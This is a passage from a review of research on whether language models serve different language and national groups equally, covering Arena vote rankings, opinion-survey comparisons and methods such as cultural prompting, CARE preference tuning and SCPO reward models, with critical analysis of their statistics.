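Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the overall ranking with a small set of rankings. In their definition, a ranking covers a vote if it gave the actual winner at least a certain probability of winning, apparently 65% for their main result. An algorithm first picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most of the remaining votes, and so on. Five rankings covered more than 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking.

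This comparison greatly favours the set, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings fits it. If each ranking's prediction for every vote were decided by a separate coin toss, and always counted as confident, at least one of the five would be right for $1-(1/2)^5$, or 97%, of the votes. The set chosen at the 65% threshold came from votes in Thai and from single types of task in Dutch, Japanese, Arabic and Romanian, and included no ranking based on English votes. It probably covers English votes because small groups produce extreme scores, not because English speakers share the preferences of Thai speakers. A fair test would use new votes, with the ranking for each chosen before its result is known, for instance by the language of the request.

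They also chose sets of models in this way. Sets of six covered 39% or 61% of the votes, depending on the algorithm, compared with 21% for the top six models in the overall ranking. Each voter saw only two models, so these figures depend on estimates from the rankings of what the voter would have thought of the other 50. Three of the overall top six were versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a more varied list would probably have covered more votes however it was chosen.

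Khalaf and colleagues instead start from maximal lotteries, the voting rule behind Nash learning. For models $i$ and $j$, let $M_{ij}$ be the share of votes for $i$ minus the share for $j$, and let $p_i$ be the probability of using model $i$. The rule requires that no rival beat the mix:

$$\sum_i p_i M_{ij}\ge 0 \quad\text{for every rival } j.$$

If one model beats every other, the rule always picks that model. Khalaf and colleagues show with an example how this can fail a minority. In each comparison between two of the example's three models, A, B and C, speakers of the same language split 80% to 20%. Most English speakers prefer A to B, A to C and B to C. Most Spanish speakers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If 60% of the votes are in English, A beats B by 80 to 20 and C by 56 to 44, so the rule always picks A, even though 80% of Spanish speakers prefer C to A. A moderate change in who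 votes also changes the outcome a lot. If the English share falls to 40%, C beats A by 56 to 44, so no model beats every other, and the rule picks A and C about 45% of the time each and B about 9%.

To avoid this, they propose a "robust" lottery, which makes the worst result in any group as good as possible. In the example, it would use A two thirds of the time and B one third. No rival could then win more than 60% of the votes in either language, compared with 80% if everyone gets A.

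They tested this on Arena by working out the mix from 80% of the votes and checking it on the other 20%. The robust mix raised the lowest win rate among the four languages and slightly lowered the highest. Because the check used separate votes, this is better evidence of real language differences than the rankings fitted to small groups. But part of the gain may come from spreading the choice over several models, which makes the result depend less on chance in the first set of votes. With the robust mix, the difference in win rate between the two sets of votes fell from about 6 points to 2.

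A lottery also assigns models at random, regardless of which one suits each user best. A service that can detect the language of a request could instead use the model that does best in that language, if it has enough votes to identify it.

### Who votes

Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, sampled 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, an older collection of chat logs connected with Arena. They found that 76.3% were in English, while English speakers make up an estimated 25.9% of internet users. For Chinese, the shares were 1.8% and an estimated 19.4%. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once. They conclude that Arena's rankings show what English-speaking early adopters prefer.

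The imbalance is real, but 76.3% is probably too high for the votes behind the later rankings. Chen and colleagues studied votes from May 2023 to August 2024, of which 57% were in English and 10.5% in Chinese. Some people write to chatbots in English although it isn't their first language, so the share of English requests overstates the share of voters from English-speaking countries.

A few heavy users can matter as much as the mix of languages. That release included a coded identifier based on each voter's network address, and the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes. In a language with only a few hundred votes, a few heavy users could largely determine the ranking.

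### How often voters reject both answers

Rankings don't show how satisfied a group is, but "both are bad" votes give some indication. Moondra and colleagues left these votes out, but Chen and colleagues counted them by language, using only pairs of models that did not change during the period.

| Language | Votes for "both are bad" | Rise per month for the same pair of models |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 15.4% | 1.7 points |
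| Korean | 15.8% | 3.8 points |
| Japanese | 16.0% | 1.5 points |
| German | 16.4% | 1.6 points |
| English | 17.2% | 1.5 points |
| Chinese | 18.6% | 2.4 points |
| Russian | 19.0% | 1.8 points |

English speakers rejected both answers about as often as everyone else, so there is no sign here of a large gap in satisfaction. However, the languages compared are all widely used, and people whom the models serve badly in their own language may switch to English or stop using the site.

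The differences between the other languages are also hard to interpret, because their speakers voted at different times and on different models. Across all languages, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, so a two-month difference in timing could produce a gap nearly as large as the one between Spanish and Russian. The most likely reason is that people came to expect more as better models appeared. The same voters became harsher over time, and the trend remained when Chen and colleagues adjusted for the type and difficulty of requests. Among votes that picked a winner, however, the stronger model's share did not change in 2024.

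Within the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 points more likely to reject both answers. Users in a country where people have more voting experience could therefore look less satisfied even if they get equally good answers.

### A French arena

A national service can collect far more votes in one language. The French government launched Compar:IA, which works much like Arena, in October 2024. By February 2026 it had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). About 89% of the prompts were in French.

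Compar:IA doesn't require an account or collect users' age, education or place of residence. Schools and universities use it widely, which may be why science, technology and education make up 32% of the topics. Its votes are therefore better evidence about students and other people who write in French than about France as a whole.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) ranks models using 137,293 French votes from the July 2026 release and compares the result with Arena's rankings. The correlation was 0.78 with Arena's French ranking and 0.79 with its overall ranking. If French speakers had distinctive preferences, the correlation with the French ranking should be higher. The evidence against a distinctive French preference is weak, however, because Arena's French ranking rests on fewer votes, which would lower its correlation, and the two comparisons used different numbers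 of models (40 and 49).

Three models from the French company Mistral ranked in the top nine. Voters could not see the models' names, so loyalty to a French company is an unlikely reason. Formatting statistically explains part of their high rankings. After Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for bold text, headings, lists, code blocks and emoji, Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th, Mistral Medium from 2nd to 15th and Mistral Small from 9th to 33rd. On the live leaderboard, adjusting for length and formatting moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st.

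It is unclear whether the adjusted ranking is better than the original. Clear formatting may make an answer more useful, and the adjusted ranking did not agree better with tests of ability. The adjustment still complicates comparisons between countries. If one arena adjusts for formatting and another doesn't, a model's rank can differ by dozens of places between them even if their users have the same tastes. Researchers would have to run the same analysis on votes in other languages to find out whether French speakers care more about formatting than other people do.

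### Dissatisfaction in ordinary conversations

Most people never vote, so companies and researchers also look for signs of dissatisfaction in the conversations. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in different languages. They used ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked disappointing answers, and tried to detect the disappointment from the user's next message.

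In the 107 English conversations, a change in how the user wrote was a useful sign. A method that looks for messages unlike the others scored 20.0% when given only the latest message and 32.8% when also given the one before. Random guessing would score 17.8%, and a perfect method 100%. Adding the earlier message raised the score by only 0.8 points in Polish and 5.0 in Spanish, and lowered it by 1.0 in Japanese.

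Repeating a request also had different meanings. In English it could be a sign of dissatisfaction, but one Japanese user told ChatGPT that it had misunderstood a question about a television programme, repeated the point, and still did not mark the answer as disappointing.

These differences may disappear in a larger study, because there were only 20 Polish, 6 Spanish and 26 Japanese conversations. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of language from that of sample size. Detection was unreliable even in English. Still, a company that tests its detector only in English has no good reason to trust it in other languages. It could conclude that Polish users are content when they are frustrated but express it differently.

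The companies that run the largest chatbots are in the best position to check whether users in some countries are less satisfied, since they can usually see roughly where a user is, which answers the user rated and whether the user came back. Termignon and colleagues point out that smaller firms, academics and public bodies generally cannot access companies' interaction data. The warning about language in Anthropic's September 2026 system card does not cover whether users in any particular country are less satisfied.

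Companies could publish useful figures without releasing any conversations. For one version of a model over one period, they could give the number of ratings and the share that were negative in each country and language. They would also need to break these figures down by type of task and ask a sample of users in each language whether the answers had helped.

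## Comparing model answers with national opinion surveys

National opinion surveys record details that public chat services don't, such as each respondent's location, age and religion. Polling organisations also choose respondents so that the results describe whole populations, including people who have never used a chatbot. Putting the same questions to a model can reveal a representation gap, but not a preference gap or a service gap, because the respondents never saw the model's answers.

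### How the comparison works

Suppose that 70% of people in a country choose the first of two options and 30% choose the second, while a model gives the first option a probability of 95%. A common measure of the difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Write $p_i$ for the country's share for option $i$, $q_i$ for the model's, and $m_i$ for their average. Then

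$$\mathrm{JSD}=\frac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}.$$

In the example, the averages are 82.5% and 17.5%. The first sum is 0.067 and the second is 0.103, so the divergence is about 0.085 bits. It would be 0 if the distributions were identical and 1 if they had no option in common. Some researchers take the square root, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, and subtract it from 1, which gives a similarity of 0.71.

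This measure ignores the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a country answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, one model always answers "a fair amount", and another always answers "not at all". The divergence is 1 bit for both models, although the first is clearly closer. The Wasserstein distance $W$ avoids this problem. It is the average number of places that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. With $N$ options, the usual score is

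$$1-\frac{W}{N-1}.$$

The two models then score 0.67 and 0. In the 70/30 example, a quarter of the answers have to move one place, so the score is 0.75. Scores from studies that use different measures therefore can't be compared directly.

Researchers also obtain the model's distribution of answers in different ways. They can read the probability the model gives to each option, ask the question many times and count the answers, or tell the model to write out percentages. Asking for percentages is close to asking the model to estimate public opinion rather than answer the question itself.

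### The first studies

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They put 1,498 questions from US surveys to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Each group was closer to overall US opinion than any model was. One OpenAI model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, so it could not match the spread of answers from a divided public, whichever option it favoured.

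In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to other countries, using 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys. The Anthropic model they tested was closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When they asked it how a Russian would answer, its answers moved closer to Russian opinion overall, but sometimes overshot. For example, it gave a 73.9% probability that a Russian would call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, although only about 31% of Russians said so.

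Tao and colleagues (2024) placed several GPT models on the two-dimensional World Values Survey map. Their answers consistently leaned towards self-expression values. Naming a country in the prompt moved the answers closer to that country's position in some cases and further away in others.

### Sixty-six countries and three periods

The widest comparison so far is Liu, Kaneko and Chu's *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). They asked eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, to write out percentages for 144 World Values Survey questions, and compared these with the answers of people in 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 had the highest average Wasserstein score, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt. These scores mean that, on a four-option question, its answers were off by about a third of a place for Americans and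 two thirds for Egyptians.

Some countries are easier to match because their opinions are close to the world average. Liu and colleagues therefore checked how well the average opinion of all the countries matched each one. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as this average for the United States and better for some other rich countries. It did worse for most countries, including Chile, where its raw score of 0.89 had seemed good.

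They also compared answers to 75 of the questions with three rounds of the survey. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest round best. But this comparison used only countries that the models already matched reasonably well, so it provides little evidence about the others.

Changing the language of the questions had a clearer effect. In a test covering ten countries, using the countries' own languages instead of English brought model answers closer to survey answers in over 82% of 240 comparisons. The average score for China rose from 0.81 to 0.84.

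Durmus and colleagues saw no such improvement in Russian, Chinese or Turkish. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) found little improvement across four models, tested on 101 questions in seven languages. The study also tried three ways of mentioning a country. The table shows how much closer each change brought the answers to the survey results, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with asking in English without naming a country.

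| Model | Question in the local language | User is from the country | Model answers as a person from the country | Model predicts a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Three of the four models matched national opinion most closely when asked to predict it, so they could estimate it better than their ordinary answers suggested. This difference between predicting and answering may also explain the conflicting results on language. Asking a question in Chinese may lead a model to estimate Chinese opinion if it has to write percentages, but may not change its response if it simply has to answer. Prediction helped most on subjects such as religion and gender roles, but all the models still did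 poorly on democracy and trust in institutions.

### Do better language skills bring closer values?

A model that is better at Danish has presumably learned more from Danish texts, so it might also be closer to Danish opinion. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, with three OpenAI models and three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They asked each model to imagine surveying a few random people about a topic and to write down what each person said, rather than to answer multiple-choice questions. A second model labelled each statement as for or against, and the researchers correlated the share in favour with the share in the real survey.

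Gemma models with better language skills matched the survey answers more closely in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this held only in English, and in Dutch the models with better skills matched less closely. Each family had only three models, so these trends are fragile. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Consistency was a better predictor than language skills of how closely the models' answers matched national opinion. The models' answers to reworded questions on the same topic varied much more than results from repeated samples of real respondents would. If two runs correlate at only 0.3, noise alone keeps the expected correlation with any country's opinions below about 0.55, the square root of 0.3. The best correlation in the study was around 0.4, so much of the apparent distance between models and countries may be noise.

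Noise has less effect on a comparison between two countries, because it lowers both correlations. When writing in Dutch, five of the six models were closer to US opinion than to Dutch opinion. When writing in Danish, three were closer to US opinion than to Danish opinion. None showed this pattern in Portuguese.

### Religion in Asia

*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compares five models' answers with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. It concludes that the models represent opinion well on most subjects but consistently fail on religion. GPT-4o mini's average Wasserstein score was 95.2% on questions that don't mention religion and 90.2% on those that do. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the scores were 94.6% and 89.9%.

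The evidence for a special problem with religion is weaker than these figures suggest. On Jensen-Shannon divergence, GPT-4o mini did about equally well on both sets of questions, and Gemini did slightly better on religion. The number of answer options may explain the difference between the two measures. Moving a quarter of the answers by one place lowers the Wasserstein score by 25 points on a two-option question but by only 8 points on a four-option one. If questions about religion tend to have fewer options, their Wasserstein scores will be lower even when the model is no further from public opinion. Religion also wasn't the worst subject for either model when the researchers divided the questions more finely. GPT-4o mini did worse on questions about demographic matters such as age and education (88.8%), and Gemini did worse on a group of miscellaneous questions (89.5%).

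Asking in the local language lowered the divergence for three small open models. The largest drop was for Gemma 3 in Sinhala, from 0.47 to 0.32. Measured by Hellinger distance instead, the same case improved only from 0.49 to 0.47.

### Fifty thousand Europeans

National averages hide the differences between people in the same country. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, therefore compared models with individuals, using the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel to the 2023–24 European Social Survey. They asked ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, each question 20 times in English and kept the most common answer. (Two of the ten were the same Mistral model at different reasoning settings.) For each question, a person's score with a model is

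$$1-\frac{|a_{\text{person}}-a_{\text{model}}|}{R},$$

where the $a$ terms are the two answers and $R$ is the number of points on the scale. If a person answers 3 and the model answers 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, the score is 1 − 5/11, or 0.55. The researchers averaged this over all the questions that every model had answered.

Swedes were closest to the models and Bulgarians furthest away. The difference was 0.09, or about one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Differences between population groups were smaller. People with more education, higher incomes and professional jobs were closer to the models. Protestants scored 0.05 higher than Muslims and Orthodox Christians, and women scored only 0.01 higher than men.

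Country alone explained between 7.3% (Mistral Large) and 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in individual scores. This was about as much as, or more than, 15 personal characteristics explained together. Country and these characteristics combined explained 28% to 43%, so most of the variation was between people with the same nationality and similar backgrounds. Some of that will be noise in how people answer surveys.

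Differences in population make-up don't explain the gap between countries. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents to have the same mix of education, income, religion and so on, the spread of the country averages hardly changed.

For most models, country mattered much less on the 21 questions about personal values than on the others, which cover subjects such as European unification, climate change and the rights of gay couples. In the personal-values questions, respondents say how much they resemble a person described in a sentence or two. The difference fits the Meta team's suggestion that nationality matters less for everyday requests than for political questions.

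The average scores are harder to interpret than the differences between groups. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, 0.745, followed by Mistral Large with 0.708. Both models tended to choose the middle of the scale. If opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 10, a model that always answered 5 would score 0.75, and one that always answered 8 would score 0.68. A high average can therefore come from neutral answers instead of shared opinions. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) also reports that models' answers for different countries all lay close together near the middle of most scales, so closeness to a country's scores did not show that a model could represent that country.

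Refusals also affect the results. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 20.8% of the requests, and the researchers left out eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most of these questions were about controversial topics or specific institutions, on which countries may differ especially widely.

### How reliable are the results?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, raise the most serious objection to this method. They argue that it assumes that a model's answers are stable, that its position on a few issues predicts its position on others, and that prompts can make it represent a particular culture. They tested all three assumptions on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

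In one test of stability, models answered 180 survey questions with the options in ascending or descending order, replying with either a number or the full text of an option. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the same data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change in question format could therefore make a model appear to move from one country's opinion to another's.

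They also had models judge pairs of job application letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The six pairs of values came from the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. The results changed significantly for three of the six when the model had to give reasons before its rating. The same was true when it rated the letters separately instead of comparing them, and when it was told that it was a job applicant or career coach instead of a hiring manager. The results also changed when the rating scale had four or six points instead of five.

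To test the second assumption, the researchers grouped 65 countries by similarity on all six of Hofstede's dimensions and then tried to recover the groups from fewer dimensions. With only one or two, the result was little better than chance, both for the models' answers and for the human data. Results on one or two dimensions are therefore a poor basis for calling a model "culturally American", but the problem is extrapolating from so few dimensions, not the models themselves.

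For the third, they told the models to answer as people from each of 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. With prompts optimised on half of the questions, the ratio was 1.94. Part of the gap may come from comparing single answers with national averages. If the standard deviation between countries is 0.114, two national averages typically differ by about 0.16 on a question, while one person's answer can easily be 0.3 from their country's average. A randomly chosen citizen would then also have a ratio of about 2, so this effect is far too small to explain the 6.14.

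Forcing a model to choose can create a bias that disappears when the model may stay neutral. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above those in others. Khan and colleagues got a similar ranking when the model had to choose. When they added a "no preference" option, the model chose it every time.

Several later results are more favourable to survey comparisons. Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options, used fewer examples and changed the percentages in the examples. The country scores before and after each change correlated at 0.966 or higher. This suggests that the order of the countries is stable, but it doesn't show that the model favours any opinion, because a model that gave every option the same probability would also have perfectly stable scores. It also doesn't show that the answers to individual questions are stable.

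In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) put 24 questions to JEV, a model that outputs only probabilities for the options. They gave it the personas of 12 Saudis and 12 otherwise matching Americans, and worded the request in eight ways. With all eight wordings, its Saudi and American answers differed in the same direction as in Hofstede's data. This is evidence that the difference is not purely random, but it covers only one model, two countries and the direction of the difference.

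Open-ended answers avoid the problem of how to arrange the options, and they are closer to how people use chatbots. But Rystrøm and colleagues found low consistency in open-ended answers, so dropping multiple choice doesn't remove the inconsistency. Dropping it may even add some, since a second model has to interpret the text.

The objection weakens some claims more than others. The absolute distance between one model and one country depends heavily on the measure, the wording and the format, and a small difference between two countries means little. The claim that models are generally closer to opinion in rich Western countries than in countries such as Egypt is more credible, because researchers have found this with different surveys, models and methods. Khan and colleagues themselves say that their work doesn't show such evaluations to be "fundamentally invalid". They recommend that researchers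 register their methods in advance and have others try to overturn the results.

### Should a model mirror national opinion?

Even with a perfectly reliable measure, researchers would still have to decide what score a model should get. Santurkar and colleagues call their measure a probe, not a benchmark to optimise, because a model that matched human opinion exactly would also reproduce human prejudices. Durmus and colleagues also make no claim about the ideal level of representation. Some researchers do set a target, such as Liu and colleagues, who suggest the average opinion of all countries as an ideal because no model can match every country at once.

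The main argument for a closer match is that one model may advise people all over the world. If it consistently favours one country's answers to contested questions, it could gradually make opinions elsewhere more alike, and it may present other views as unusual. This worry is reasonable, but it is a reason to make models less one-sided, and copying each country's majority is only one way to do that.

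Models would often be wrong to copy a country's majority opinion. The European Social Survey asks whether climate change comes from natural processes or human activity, and a model could match a sceptical country more closely only by being less accurate. The survey also asks whether gay and lesbian couples should have the same right to adopt as other couples. In a country where most people say no, a model that gave the same answer would score higher for that country but serve gay users worse.

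Survey comparisons also fit poorly with conversations, where each user sees only one answer. To reproduce a 70/30 split, a model would have to give a randomly chosen 30% of users the minority's view, and no user would see that opinion was divided. A better answer to many contested questions would explain that people disagree and set out the main positions. The survey method cannot credit such an answer, and usually counts it as a refusal or leaves it out.

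Matching public opinion is the right aim when the task is to report it. Someone who asks what Nigerians think about a subject, or who uses a model to simulate survey respondents, needs figures close to the real ones. *Implicit bias in digital health* reports that models best matched the health attitudes of internet users and of richer, more educated people. This could do harm, because a health authority that relied on the models to monitor public attitudes would learn least about the people it most needs to reach. When a user asks a model to write in their name, it should represent that user's own opinion rather than their country's average.

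### Does a poor match mean worse service?

There is little evidence that alignment generalises across cultures. Studies comparing model answers with national opinion surveys did not have the survey respondents use the models, so they cannot show whether GPT-5.5 is less useful to Bulgarians than to Swedes.

Some indirect evidence suggests that how closely a model matches a population's opinions is largely separate from how well it serves that population. In Ryan and colleagues' results for Nigerian English, service improved while the match with opinion got relatively worse. Among the OpenAI models that Rystrøm and colleagues tested, better Dutch didn't bring a closer match with Dutch opinion. Shankar and colleagues also tested whether models preferred stereotyped statements about religious groups. GPT-4o mini chose the less stereotyped statement in about 92% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in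 about 68%, although their survey scores on religion were almost the same. Part of the gap arose because Gemini more often gave no usable answer. Two models aren't enough to establish a rule, but here a similar match with public opinion clearly didn't mean similar treatment of religious minorities.

Surveys may also be a poor guide to what people want in a particular situation. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to fill in standard questionnaires about their values, then say which values should take priority in realistic requests to a chatbot, for instance about family duties. The questionnaire answers only weakly predicted these priorities, and the same person's priorities could reverse from one topic to another. A model that perfectly matched a country's questionnaire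 answers could still give advice that people there would reject.

A fairly simple study could test directly whether a poor match between a person's opinions and a model's is a warning of worse service. Researchers could survey people in several countries, measure how closely each person's answers match a model's, and then have them use that model for ordinary tasks and for advice on contested subjects. They could check whether people whose answers were further from the model's were less satisfied or completed fewer tasks than others in the same country.

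## Attempts to close the gap for known groups

A developer who knows that a model serves some group badly can name the group's culture in the prompt, train on the group's preferences, change the training objective, or build a separate model for the region. All four remedies require some knowledge of the group. Changing the prompt takes almost no work and leaves the model unchanged, while a regional model needs large amounts of local text.

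### Naming the culture in the prompt

Cultural prompting means telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country would. Tao and colleagues found that it brought the answers of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o closer to survey results for 71% to 81% of countries and territories, according to the review *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Mitigating Cultural Bias Against Arabs and Muslims* (2025).

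*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) gives results by country for later models. The table shows the distance between a model's survey answers and each country's, first with no country in the prompt and then with that country named. Smaller numbers mean a closer match.

| Country | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 252 → 98 | 255 → 253 |
| India | 168 → 81 | 187 → 128 |
| China | 258 → 180 | 237 → 181 |
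| Iran | 154 → 126 | 202 → 203 |
| France | 153 → 209 | 205 → 159 |
| United States | 52 → 98 | 87 → 83 |

Across the six countries, the total distance fell by 24% for DeepSeek and 14% for GPT-5. But the models sometimes moved towards the wrong country. GPT-5 came much closer to Chinese answers when the prompt named Iran (a distance of 84) than when it named China (181). DeepSeek was closer to Iranian answers when the prompt named India (78) than when it named Iran (126). The prompts may have evoked a vague idea of a non-Western country rather than knowledge of a particular one, although some of this could be noise.

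The effect of cultural prompts also depends on the language they are written in. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), they reduced the combined distance to the United States and China by 18.7% in English but only 4.9% in Chinese. People who write to a model in their own language may therefore benefit less.

Software can also search for better prompts. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren and Cook, 2026) used DSPy to adjust prompts for open models until their answers moved closer to survey results. This often worked better than writing prompts by hand. Because DSPy optimised the prompts for survey answers, the improvement may not extend to ordinary advice.

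Cultural prompts can make a model less accurate. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on quiz questions about India and the United States. Telling the models to answer as an average person from the relevant country reduced the accuracy gap from 16.1 to 14.4 points, but also lowered accuracy for both countries.

The evidence that cultural prompting reduces stereotypes is poor. According to the review, it reduced stereotypes by 76% and religious prejudice by 34%, but the survey answers that Tao and colleagues studied can't measure either. Any company that builds on a language model can add a cultural prompt, and users can write their own. It is unclear how many companies or users do so.

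### Preference data from native speakers

A prompt can only draw on what the model has already learned. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on native speakers' judgements. They collected 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, mostly about the culture of the language they were written in. Existing datasets had little on everyday customs, so native speakers who had lived abroad searched online forums for stories of culture shock and wrote new questions. One question was whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film or the trailers start.

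Native speakers rated answers from nine models on a scale from 1 to 10, and the best and worst answers to each question formed a pair for DPO. The tuned models then answered 150 new questions per culture, and GPT-4o scored their answers on the same scale by comparing them with reference answers. Its scores correlated at 0.93 with those of native speakers.

| Model | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
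| Gemma 2 9B | 5.33 → 5.85 | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.62 → 5.06 | 7.29 → 7.61 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.30 → 3.87 | 3.78 → 4.89 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.11 → 2.39 | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

All twelve scores rose, by 0.4 points on average, though chance could explain the smallest gains. If the change on a single question has a standard deviation of 2 points, the average over 150 questions has a margin of error of about 0.3. Three of the four Japanese gains are smaller than that.

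Guo and colleagues conclude that preference tuning helps only models that already have some knowledge of a culture. Mistral fits this conclusion, but Llama also started with low scores and gained the most.

General preference data in the right language can also help. In Arabic, a translated general dataset raised Llama's score to 3.88, slightly more than CARE did. But in 10 of the 12 cases, CARE did better than every general dataset tested. Supervised fine-tuning on CARE's written answers was much less effective than DPO, and lowered Qwen's Chinese score from 7.29 to 5.40. Prompting gave mixed results. Telling the model to play a role raised Qwen's Chinese score to 7.94 without any training, but lowered Gemma's Arabic score from 5.33 to 4.07.

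Guo and colleagues used MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, to check whether tuning had damaged Llama's general ability. Its English score was 69.1% before tuning and 69.0% or 69.1% afterwards, depending on the culture. Scores on similar tests in Arabic and Chinese changed by at most 0.3 points, and the Japanese score rose by 1.4. These results suggest that Llama kept its factual knowledge, but the tests don't measure whether it got worse for cultures outside the dataset. It may have, because training only on questions about foreign cultures made it worse on local ones. An even mix of local and foreign questions gave the best local scores.

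The annotators rewrote overgeneralised answers, and the team avoided highly sensitive topics. Gender bias barely changed on the one general test that measured it, and no general test covered cultural stereotypes. Three of the researchers work at Sony, but they do not name a product that uses the data.

### A reward model for each country

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, adapted a general reward model to individual countries. Their method, SCPO, uses the general model to decide which of a country's recorded choices matter most. Write $r_g$ for the general model's score. Filtering keeps a pair only if the general model gives the rater's actual choice a probability below a cut-off $c$:

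$$\sigma\big(r_g(x,y_w)-r_g(x,y_l)\big)<c.$$

With $c=0.5$, this leaves only the choices that the general model predicts wrongly. Each remaining pair's contribution to the usual reward model loss is then multiplied by a weight:

$$W=\min\left(1,\ e^{(r_g(x,y_w)-r_g(x,y_l))/b}\right).$$

Suppose a Mexican rater prefers an answer that the general model scores 1 to one that it scores 2. The general model gives that choice a probability of 0.27, so the pair stays. With $b=1$, its weight is 0.37. If the rejected answer had scored 5, the weight would be 0.02.

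SCPO gives a low weight to choices that strongly disagree with the general model because they may be mistakes or reflect faulty answers. One faulty answer, about slicing a cheesecake, ended in stray computer code. But a deep cultural disagreement would also get a low weight, so SCPO may learn least from the choices that most distinguish a country.

Oh and colleagues tested SCPO on PRISM participants from seven countries. The table shows the percentage of choices that a small OpenAssistant reward model predicted correctly for people whose ratings it had not trained on. "Ordinary tuning" uses all of a country's training pairs with equal weight.

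| Country | General model | Ordinary tuning | SCPO, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.6 | 60.9 ± 1.5 | 63.4 ± 1.3 |
| Chile | 54.5 | 60.0 ± 0.1 | 59.9 ± 0.7 |
| New Zealand | 56.6 | 62.6 ± 1.4 | 62.3 ± 0.6 |
| Australia | 59.6 | 59.9 ± 0.8 | 60.3 ± 0.6 |
| Canada | 60.4 | 63.6 ± 0.9 | 66.1 ± 0.2 |
| Israel | 63.0 | 66.0 ± 1.1 | 67.8 ± 0.5 |
| South Africa | 64.1 | 61.8 ± 0.3 | 64.2 ± 0.4 |
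| Average | 58.6 | 62.1 | 63.4 |

Ordinary tuning therefore added 3.6 points on average, and SCPO added another 1.3. The error bars come from three training runs with the data in different orders, but the researchers don't define them. Taken at face value, they imply an uncertainty of about 0.5 points on the 1.3-point gain, which would suggest that the gain is real.

But the error bars leave out the uncertainty from testing on few people. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of 122 pairs for Mexico and 462 for Chile, with the other countries in between. If the two tuned reward models disagree on one pair in five, the difference in their average accuracy has a margin of error of about 2 points. That margin would be larger if choices made by the same person tend to be alike.

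The "best settings" were those that scored best in trials on the same test data, which favours SCPO. With the original settings, SCPO averaged 62.7%, only 0.6 points above ordinary tuning. SCPO's extra gain therefore does not clearly exceed noise, while the 3.6-point gain from ordinary tuning probably does. There is some evidence that the filter selects useful pairs, because training on the 58% of pairs it kept gave 63.7%, compared with 60.3% for a random 58%.

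A larger reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, gained almost nothing from tuning. It averaged 62.6% before tuning, 62.9% after ordinary tuning, 61.8% with SCPO's best settings and 63.0% with weighting but no filtering.

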